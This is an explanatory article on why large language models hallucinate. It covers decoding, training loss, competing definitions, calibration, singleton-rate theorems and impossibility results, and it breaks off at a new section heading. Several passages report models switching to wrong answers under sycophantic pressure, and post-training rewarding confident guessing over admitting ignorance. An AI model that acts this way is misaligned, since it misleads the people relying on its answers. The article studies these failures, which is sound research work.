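# Why Large Language Models Are Unreliable: Hallucination, Training Data and Causal Reasoning

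## What language models are trained to do and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many tools that write software, search the web or summarise documents. Much of their output is accurate, but some is false, and the false parts tend to read just like the true ones. An invented court case, for example, comes with a believable name and citation. Researchers and journalists call false but believable output a hallucination.

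There are three common explanations for why large language models are unreliable. The first is that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The second is that the training text has gaps and errors. The third is that a system trained on statistical patterns in text has no grasp of the causes behind them. Judging any of these explanations requires some knowledge of how a model produces a sentence. It also requires an agreed definition of "hallucination", which the field lacks.

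### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example "The dog barks at the", after which "cat" and "postman" are both likely. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three words are possible and the model gives "cat" 0.5, "postman" 0.3 and "moon" 0.2. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

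P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The next token can be picked in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. One adjustment, temperature (T), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.42 at T = 2. Nucleus sampling removes the least likely tokens before the draw, so a cut-off of 0.8 excludes "moon".

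Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Sampling explains why the answers varied but not why they were wrong, since greedy decoding would have repeated one date, very possibly a wrong one.

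### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text (the corpus) and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy loss. Where the same words have several possible continuations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of those continuations in the text.

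That loss does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. It favors true statements only indirectly, because people write many of them. As Fisher points out, "The capital of France is Paris" appears far more often than the same sentence with Berlin in it, so the likely continuation is also the correct one. For an obscure person's birthday, the training text may contain no such consensus, or no mention at all. Kalai and colleagues reject word-by-word generation, in which a model may start a sentence it cannot finish truthfully, as the basic explanation for hallucination. Their analysis holds for any method of fitting a model to a distribution of text, and people also produce one word at a time.

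Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given an exam question, it may well write another one. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example dialogues, then have people or other models rank its answers and use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the preferred kind more likely. They also reward answers that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematical problem. Such training helped produce the "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they reply. Reinforcement learning changes the target from matching a corpus to earning a reward for a whole answer, so the model's behavior depends heavily on what the graders reward. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

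### Rival definitions

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. The definition also implies that the model presents the falsehood as fact. This is now the usual meaning of the word, but it is fairly recent. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation soon applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to include false claims about the world.

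Some researchers want to keep the older idea. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an output as a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's training text or with the input. They treat truth about the world separately and call it factuality. One reason they give is that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, and authorities can be disputed. Another is that the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer avoids hallucinating but is no better informed, whereas retrieval, which looks up documents when a question comes in, supplies facts the model lacked.

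Both camps use the labels intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article says the regulator approved it in 2019. A summary that adds a Chinese trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is extrinsic. In the older usage, an extrinsic hallucination was anything the source could not confirm. Bang and colleagues redefine it as inconsistency with the training text, and Kalai and colleagues as a contradiction of the training text or of external reality, so two papers that report "extrinsic hallucinations" may have counted different things.

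Liu and colleagues try to fit all of this into one scheme. An evaluator chooses a reference world W, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. The evaluator then breaks the output into claims, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false relative to W and P. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address answers that fictional characters have none. That answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world. The scheme requires evaluators to state which reference world they are using, but it does not determine which one they should choose.

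### Hard cases

The two main definitions agree on the textbook example and come apart quickly after that.

| Case | Plausible falsehood presented as fact | Output not grounded in the prompt or training text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented birthday | Hallucination | Hallucination, extrinsic |
| Fact true at the training cutoff, false now | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Faithful summary of a false document | Not a hallucination if it attributes the claims to the document | Not a hallucination |
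| Lucky guess | Not a hallucination | Hallucination, if nothing in the training text supported it |
| Requested fiction | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination, but only by a special exemption |
| Miscounted letter in a word from the prompt | Hallucination | Hallucination, intrinsic |
| Error copied from the training text | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

Bang and colleagues illustrate outdated facts with a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, it answers Tokyo. This is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it is consistent with the training text, so they class the error as poor factuality rather than hallucination.

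Their example of a false document is a text that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A user asks where, according to the document, the Games took place, and the model answers Paris. They class this answer as a hallucination even though it is true. Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is written out in full. "According to the document, the Games were in Paris" is false, so the answer is false as well as ungrounded. The faithful reply, "Mars", is a true statement about the document. It becomes a false statement about the world only if the model drops the attribution, which happens easily in summaries.

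Lucky guesses are the most awkward case for a definition of hallucination based on falsehood. If a model picks a birthday at random and happens to be right, its method was as bad as if it had picked one of the 364 wrong dates. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) addresses a related question, how far a model should change its answer in response to what a user tells it. It judges the change by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the change turned out to be correct. By the same standard, a lucky guess would be a failure. The standard is hard to apply from outside the model, however, because a single correct answer looks the same whether or not the model guessed.

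Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort a model's wrong answers by repeatedly rewording the question without adding hints. If any rewording brings out the right answer, they conclude that the knowledge was accessible and call the error a semantic illusion, after a puzzle in which people who know that Noah built the ark still answer a question about the animals Moses took aboard. If no rewording brings out either the right answer or an expression of doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels stabilise after about ten rewordings. But the typical question labelled a semantic illusion got a correct answer in only about one in six rewordings for one model and one in eight for another. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, particularly when a question has few plausible answers.

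The definition of hallucination needs the phrase "presented as fact" to exclude fiction that a user requests. Fisher observes that a user who asks for a story neither wants nor expects reliable information, so the story's sentences are not to be assessed as true or false. Read literally, a definition based only on whether the training text supports the output would count every original short story as a hallucination.

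Errors copied from training text matter most for the wider argument about causes. Bang and colleagues do not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training text supports it. On that definition, a model that repeats a popular myth is not hallucinating, so bad training text no longer counts as a cause of hallucination in many of the cases where it does most harm. The definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders seldom have access to the full training text. Bang and colleagues address this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookshop. For anyone who relies on a model's answers, it is more useful to define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which can be checked without access to the training text.

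### Lies, sycophancy and miscalculation

On the usual philosophical account, to lie is to assert something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. Hallucination requires neither belief nor intent. Calling an output a hallucination means judging the text against the facts, without making any claim about what happened inside the model.

Sycophancy is defined by why a model makes a claim. In factual sycophancy, the model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject, because the user seems to hold it. The result may be a plausible falsehood, so sycophancy can overlap with hallucination, but in these cases the model could have given the right answer without the user's influence. Shapira and colleagues tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly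 and added a claim in favour of a wrong option to each. The models often switched to the wrong option, and did so more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. These results are evidence against the idea that the models were trying to please the user. A further test also included correct suggestions on questions the models had first answered wrongly. Opus 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 in this test, but also less willing to change its answer for a credible source. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

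Miscalculation overlaps with hallucination too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models from spring 2025 gave answers as high as 7. The word was in the prompt, but the model received it as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. A wrong count stated as fact is a hallucination on either definition. More working fixes the count, but it can't correct the invented birthday, because the model never learned the real one. An error that the model corrects in its working before it answers is not a hallucination.

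### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Text-only language models perceive nothing, which is the standard objection to the word. *Confabulation* (2024) records why some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory: it doesn't suggest sensory experience or consciousness, it signals the absence of malice, and it is more considerate of people with mental disorders. But it is still a metaphor from psychiatry, and it implies that a falsehood appears where a memory is missing, which fits the invented birthday much better than the miscounted letter. Kim and colleagues therefore reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist through every rewording.

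The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that both words are too generous to language models. They proposed "bullshit" instead, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to its truth. As Fisher sets out their view, "hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and "soft" bullshit does not. They argue that language models produce at least the soft kind. The term applies to true outputs as well as false ones, because on this view a correct answer is correct by accident.

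Fisher accepts part of this, but objects that a program without mental states may not be a speaker at all, any more than the wind is when it makes a "shhh" in the trees, in which case it cannot be indifferent to what it says. She suggests a test that does not require the system to have a mind. A system fails if it answers a request for facts with a factual claim that it has not first assessed for truth. Models can fail this test, but they do not always have to. Fisher gave ChatGPT the same prompt in October and November 2023, about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. The first time, it produced a cheerful account of the accident that included photographers. The second time, it replied that there was no record of any such event. She could not tell what had changed, and two conversations prove little about the mechanism, but they show that the behaviour was not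 fixed.

Each word suggests a different repair. If models misperceive, they need better input; if they fill gaps, they need more knowledge or a greater tendency to output "I don't know"; if they are indifferent to truth, they need a process that checks claims before they are output. Indifference fairly describes the pretraining loss, but it fits less well once developers reward correct answers. Only experiments can show whether a trained model has internal signals that track truth.

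### Calibration and the meanings of confidence

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For example, if a model gives 50 answers a probability of 0.9 and another 50 a probability of 0.6, it is calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct. A model that got the same 75 answers right but gave all 100 a probability of 0.95 would be overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it gave every answer 0.75, it would be calibrated, but its probabilities wouldn't help find the 25 mistakes.

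A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays and draws one at random is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a closely related theorem about base models. Pretraining pushes towards calibration, since the loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, but post-training can reduce it. OpenAI found in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

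All of this concerns the model's probability, which is only one of the things people call confidence. A model assigns a separate probability to each wording of an answer, so the probability of the answer itself is the sum across wordings. If a model gives 0.30 to "3 March", 0.25 to "March 3" and 0.15 to "the third of March", its probability for the date is 0.70, although no single wording has more than 0.30.

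A model's stated certainty may not match the underlying probability, because the words "I am 90% sure" are themselves generated text. Tone can also be misleading, since "Her birthday is 3 March" sounds certain whether the probability behind it was 0.99 or 0.02. Kim and colleagues are referring to tone when they restrict hallucination to "confident" errors, since they count any answer as confident if it expresses no doubt. Their audit found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident or plausible error, although 23 of the 24 authors who answered their survey thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart. The confusion also affects detection tools. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident false ones.

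Chatbot users ordinarily see only the wording of an answer. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, note that a model's good internal calibration is not automatically conveyed to users, and they cite experiments in which people relied too heavily on wrong answers given in confident language. They also had 193 people question chatbots in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations and then rate the output on a scale from −1 to +1. Factual accuracy scored 0.34, ease of checking sources 0.18, and freedom from deceptive presentation 0.09.

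## Why accurate training text still yields false statements

Pretraining rewards a model for giving probability to text it has not yet seen, and some of that probability goes to false statements even if every training sentence is true. A model could avoid falsehoods by only repeating its training sentences word for word, or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but pretraining produces neither kind of model. Kalai and colleagues formalized this link between pretraining and error in a theorem that gives a minimum error rate for a well-calibrated model.

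### From producing statements to judging them

The proof compares the task of producing a valid statement with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues call the second task the Is-It-Valid problem. Any model that produces statements can also be used to judge them, because it assigns each one a probability. If those probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are valid, a calibrated model must also produce errors.

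Let X be a finite set of plausible statements, divided into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| statements respectively. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability because the theorem assumes an error-free corpus. The model's outputs follow a distribution p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the share of its outputs that are false.

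In the judging task, a coin toss decides where each test statement comes from. On heads it comes from the training distribution, and on tails it is an error picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share it gets wrong is err_iiv, which would be ½ for blind guessing. For every model,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

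The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold. If A is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model produces such statements and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The classifier can err by accepting a falsehood or by rejecting a true statement. Each falsehood appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the classifier accepts it only if the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|. An accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For the second kind of mistake, suppose the rejected truths make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ = 0, statements at or below the 1/|E| threshold also make up 30% of the model's output.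 Only a small share of the output, at most |V|/|E|, can consist of true statements below the threshold, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% is false.

For example, a question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training distribution always gives the date, but the sample of text the model learned from happened not to include it.

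| The model's answer | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date drawn evenly from all 365 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| The same wrong date every time | 0.501 | 1 | Below 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" every time | 0.500 | 1 | Below 0 | 0 |

The random guesser is calibrated, and the theorem determines its error rate almost exactly. The other two models are equally miscalibrated, but one is always wrong and the other never is, and the theorem gives no information about either error rate. A large δ allows a low error rate but doesn't make one likely.

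### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Suppose a model produces above-threshold statements 60% of the time, although they make up only 50% of the training distribution. The difference, δ, is 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of all those statements by a number slightly below one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, lowers the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment has a magnitude of exactly δ. As long as δ is above zero, a simple change would reduce the loss, so training should lead to that change if the model is flexible enough.

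This is a weak form of calibration, and the evidence that real models have it is indirect. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on four-option multiple-choice questions, but the theorem concerns whole statements and a threshold of 1/|E|, which is tiny for open-ended text. A developer could estimate δ by comparing how often the model's probability exceeds the threshold for training samples and for generated samples.

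The argument does not apply to post-training, which has other objectives. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a finished assistant should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### Facts that follow no pattern

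The bound is only informative when err_iiv is large. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and err_iiv is close to zero. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and Kalai and colleagues analyse them using a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each prompt c has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is picked uniformly at random, independently of every other prompt. The training text contains the correct answer with some fixed probability and "I don't know" otherwise.

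A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 can estimate how often a question will concern a fact that the training text left out, even when the missing facts are unknown. If we remove one training example, its fact is missing from the rest if and only if it appeared once. The share of examples whose fact appears only once therefore estimates the probability that the next example will contain a new fact. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

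A corpus might contain ten birthday statements, with five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people known only from their obituaries. The singleton rate is the number of people who appear only once divided by the number of training examples, not the number of people, so here it is 2/10. About one in five further statements should therefore concern somebody new.

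The step from unseen facts to errors relies on a change in the order of events. The training text carries no information about an unseen answer, so the mathematics is the same if someone draws that answer after training has ended. By then the classifier has already accepted or rejected each of the 365 dates, and on average it will be wrong about half the time on that prompt. Doubling err_iiv then gives roughly the missing mass, which is roughly the singleton rate, sr. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

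err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and the third term is an allowance for sampling error. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the figures in percentage points are:

| | N = 100 million | N = 1 million | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
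| Subtract the sampling allowance | 1.5 | 11.8 | 32.9 |
| Lower bound before subtracting δ | 18.0 | 7.7 | None |

In Kalai and colleagues' summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This is a fair summary for unlimited examples and perfect calibration. The guarantee is weaker when N is finite, and N counts only statements of the kind in question, not all the text in the corpus. With a million birthday statements, the theorem guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 8%, and a δ of 0.08 would reduce that minimum to zero.

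Errors can still be common even when the guaranteed minimum is low. Much of the allowance comes from rounding in the last steps of the proof. Without that rounding, the allowance at a million examples falls from 12 points to about 4, which raises the bound to nearly 16%. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound by describing a calibrated algorithm that stores every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. At a million examples, it errs at most about 21% of the time. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated learner can achieve in this simplified world, and a real model could do much worse.

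The bound also depends on the number of possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one, so 2/min|E_c| equals 2 and the bound rules out no error rate. Because err weights each prompt by how often it occurs in the training distribution, someone who asks only about obscure people would meet far more errors than the average. According to the *Nature* version, models rarely hallucinate about country capitals, which all appear repeatedly in the training text.

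Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not solve the problem, since the theorem holds however many there are. A calibrated model abstains at the same rate as its sources, even though the facts missing from its training data differ from the facts the writers didn't know. If writers leave 30% of birthday questions unanswered, the model will leave about 30% unanswered and supply dates for the others, including people whose birthdays it was never trained on.

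This theorem adds prompts and abstention to one that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They showed that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, and that this lower bound cannot be raised much. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) lists the earlier proof's assumptions: each document contains one statement, false statements never occur in the corpus, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

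The earlier bound is useful only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, because it subtracts three times the ratio of true to false statements, divided by the permitted chance of failure. For birthdays alone, with 364 false dates for each true one, that term is 3/364 divided by 0.01, or 0.82, at 99% confidence. This exceeds the whole singleton rate in the example, so the earlier theorem gives no guarantee there. The 2025 version replaces that term with 2/364.

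### Errors with other causes

Some errors arise because a model cannot represent a pattern in its training text. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings. Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must make the same prediction for each and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

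The general result covers multiple-choice questions with C options and no way to abstain:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

G is a family of classifiers obtained from one type of model, and opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate any of them can reach. For the trigram model, C = 2 and opt(G) = ½, so the bound is ½. The bound has no δ term, so it applies even if the model is miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same class, because DeepSeek-R1 can count letters in cases where DeepSeek-V3 failed, although the two models probably had similar training.

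Computational hardness is a further cause. Suppose that a prompt gives an encrypted message and asks for the original. The answer follows from a rule, but without the secret key no efficient method can find it in a secure system. If a model's classifier does only slightly better than chance at recognising correct decryptions, with an error rate of (1 − β)/2, then the model outputs wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

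1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

where |M| is the number of possible messages. With a million messages and β = 0.01, that is about 99% before subtracting δ. Here too "I don't know" would be a valid response, and a calibrated model fails to give it because its training text contains answers.

Models may also make errors because of distribution shift, when users' prompts differ from those in training. For example, a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training text, and some models may answer it wrongly. Kalai and colleagues don't prove a separate theorem for distribution shift. Their main theorem assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as those in training. They accept that this is unrealistic and expect even more errors when it fails. False statements in the training text would add further errors.

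### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments testing whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate in trained models. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on film records that each listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more. Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

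The hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but only half as fast. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay far below the singleton rate without violating the bound. Miao and Kearns chose not to fit precise coefficients because these varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so the singleton rate alone would not have let them predict a new model's hallucination rate.

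They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates were again associated with fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a few training examples many times. According to the theory, miscalibration should permit fewer errors. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving without the repetition.

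The 40% figure has drawn the most attention, but it comes from a model designed differently from today's chatbots. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The published article lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the check was not wholly independent of the theory's originators.

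Uzunoglu and colleagues tested a related prediction in November 2026. If singletons govern how much probability a model gives to unseen statements, they should also govern how often it produces new, true statements. The researchers trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons consistently produced more exact matches, and differences in the variety of the training data did not explain this. The relationship weakened when repeated training increased calibration error, which the theory also predicts. The experiments counted only discoveries, so they support the link between singletons and novelty but do not show how many false statements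 the models also produced.

Testing this prediction directly on a leading commercial model would require counting how often each fact appears in its training text, which companies rarely release. The supporting evidence therefore comes from small models and artificial facts.

### Objections to the theory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine how the Kalai–Vempala framework defines truth. In the framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the corpus has some chance of producing. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia counts as true and every other statement as a hallucination. The framework cannot represent a statement that is true because it follows from others.

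A model's innovation rate is the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Das and Srivastava also prove that, under the framework's assumptions, a model with a nonzero innovation rate almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its probability widely, most of it falls on falsehoods because truths are rare. If it concentrates on a few new statements, it has no information about which ones are true and will almost certainly choose badly. Deliberate miscalibration can therefore help only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements.

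Their proof also gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the corpus. Without an extra assumption about probabilities, the original bound became empty once the corpus grew large enough, which left open the possibility that more text alone would end hallucination. They also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rose together. This result adds little to the case, because they counted text as hallucination when a judge did not recognise it as a review.

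The most serious weakness is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that, under this assumption, any learning method has almost no chance of making a discovery. Yet frontier models have contributed to new results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Statements in mathematics and science constrain one another, so the statements a model has seen can be good evidence for one unseen statement over another.

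Uzunoglu and colleagues replace the assumption with a "frontier" of candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the candidates a model puts forward must then lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, the model produces one falsehood per discovery if every candidate has even odds of being true, and one per nine discoveries if every candidate has a 90% chance. How much a model hallucinates when it goes beyond its text therefore depends on how well the text lets it rank the possibilities, and the text gives it little basis for ranking possible birthdays.

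The arbitrary-facts theorem of 2025 avoids part of this objection because it is meant to cover only facts with no pattern. But real facts are seldom so isolated. For example, twins share a birthday, and a person's birthplace is a good guide to their first language. The central step of the proof also fails when the system has a search tool, because that step requires the system to have no information about an unseen answer. Kalai and colleagues are right that search does not remove every error, but the singleton rate in the training text no longer sets the minimum error rate once the system can search.

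### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers go further and conclude that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue this in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using the theory of computation. They treat a language model as a computable function from strings to strings. A second computable function, f, gives the only correct output for every input. They say the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

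The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and a list of all possible inputs. It then constructs a truth function that disagrees with the first model on the first input, with the second model on the second input, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. If the correct output for each input is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

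The logic is sound, but the truth function is artificial, built to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. The theorem rules out a single model that is right about every input under every computable truth function. Nobody needs such a model, and the theorem does not show that models must fail on the questions people actually ask. It also does not give an error rate. A model could err on infinitely many inputs without any user noticing if it erred only on questions longer than a billion characters.

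*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the negative result, in which a question may have several acceptable answers and every model fails infinitely often under the same set of standards. It also argues that the probability of encountering the questions a model fails on can be made negligible.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) often appears alongside these results, although its main theorem is positive. A generator receives an endless list of valid strings from an unknown language, which is one of a known collection of candidates, and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it can still reach a point after which every string it produces is new and valid.

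To avoid false output, a generator may have to give up breadth, leaving out some valid strings. Suppose the target language is the even numbers and the generator has seen 4, 8 and 12. If it assumes that all whole numbers belong, it will produce some odd ones, but if it keeps to multiples of 4, it will never be wrong and never produce 2 or 6. The algorithm in the proof avoids errors by narrowing its output as it sees more examples. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), gave a strict definition of breadth, under which a generator must eventually be able to produce every unseen string in the language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) then found that validity and breadth conflict under every formal definition of breadth proposed up to that point. More recent work studies how much breadth a generator must give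 up. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), for example, measures breadth by density, roughly the proportion of the language that the generator covers.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Effect of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, arbitrary facts | True training text; random, independent answers; small δ | Errors at about the singleton rate or above | Abstaining on every unknown fact makes δ large, so the bound no longer applies |
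| *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* | True training text; truths rare; unseen statements equally likely to be true; calibration | Errors at about the singleton rate or above | Not included |
| Das and Srivastava | Truths rare; unseen statements equally likely to be true | Any model that produces new statements almost certainly hallucinates | Not included |
| Xu and colleagues | One correct output for every input; any computable truth function | Some truth function defeats each model infinitely often | An error, unless f itself abstains |
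| *Language Generation in the Limit* | Endless valid examples; no corrections; known collection of candidates | Errors can stop, but the proof's algorithm loses breadth | Not included |

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and calculations such as "3 + 8", and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. It falls outside the arbitrary-facts theorem because it is badly calibrated to ordinary text, and it falls outside the result by Xu and colleagues only if "I don't know" counts as an acceptable output.

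The counterexample shows that hallucination is not inevitable for all possible systems, but it gives up nearly everything that makes a language model useful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe the same tradeoff. A useful assistant needs to answer far more than a fixed list of questions, and to abstain on the right ones it needs some signal of which answers it has grounds for. Pretraining on true text does not make a model act on such a signal, and post-training often discourages it from doing so by rewarding guesses. The breadth results assume that the generator gets no feedback on its mistakes, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination while a model continues to produce new statements.

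## Why models guess when they do not know

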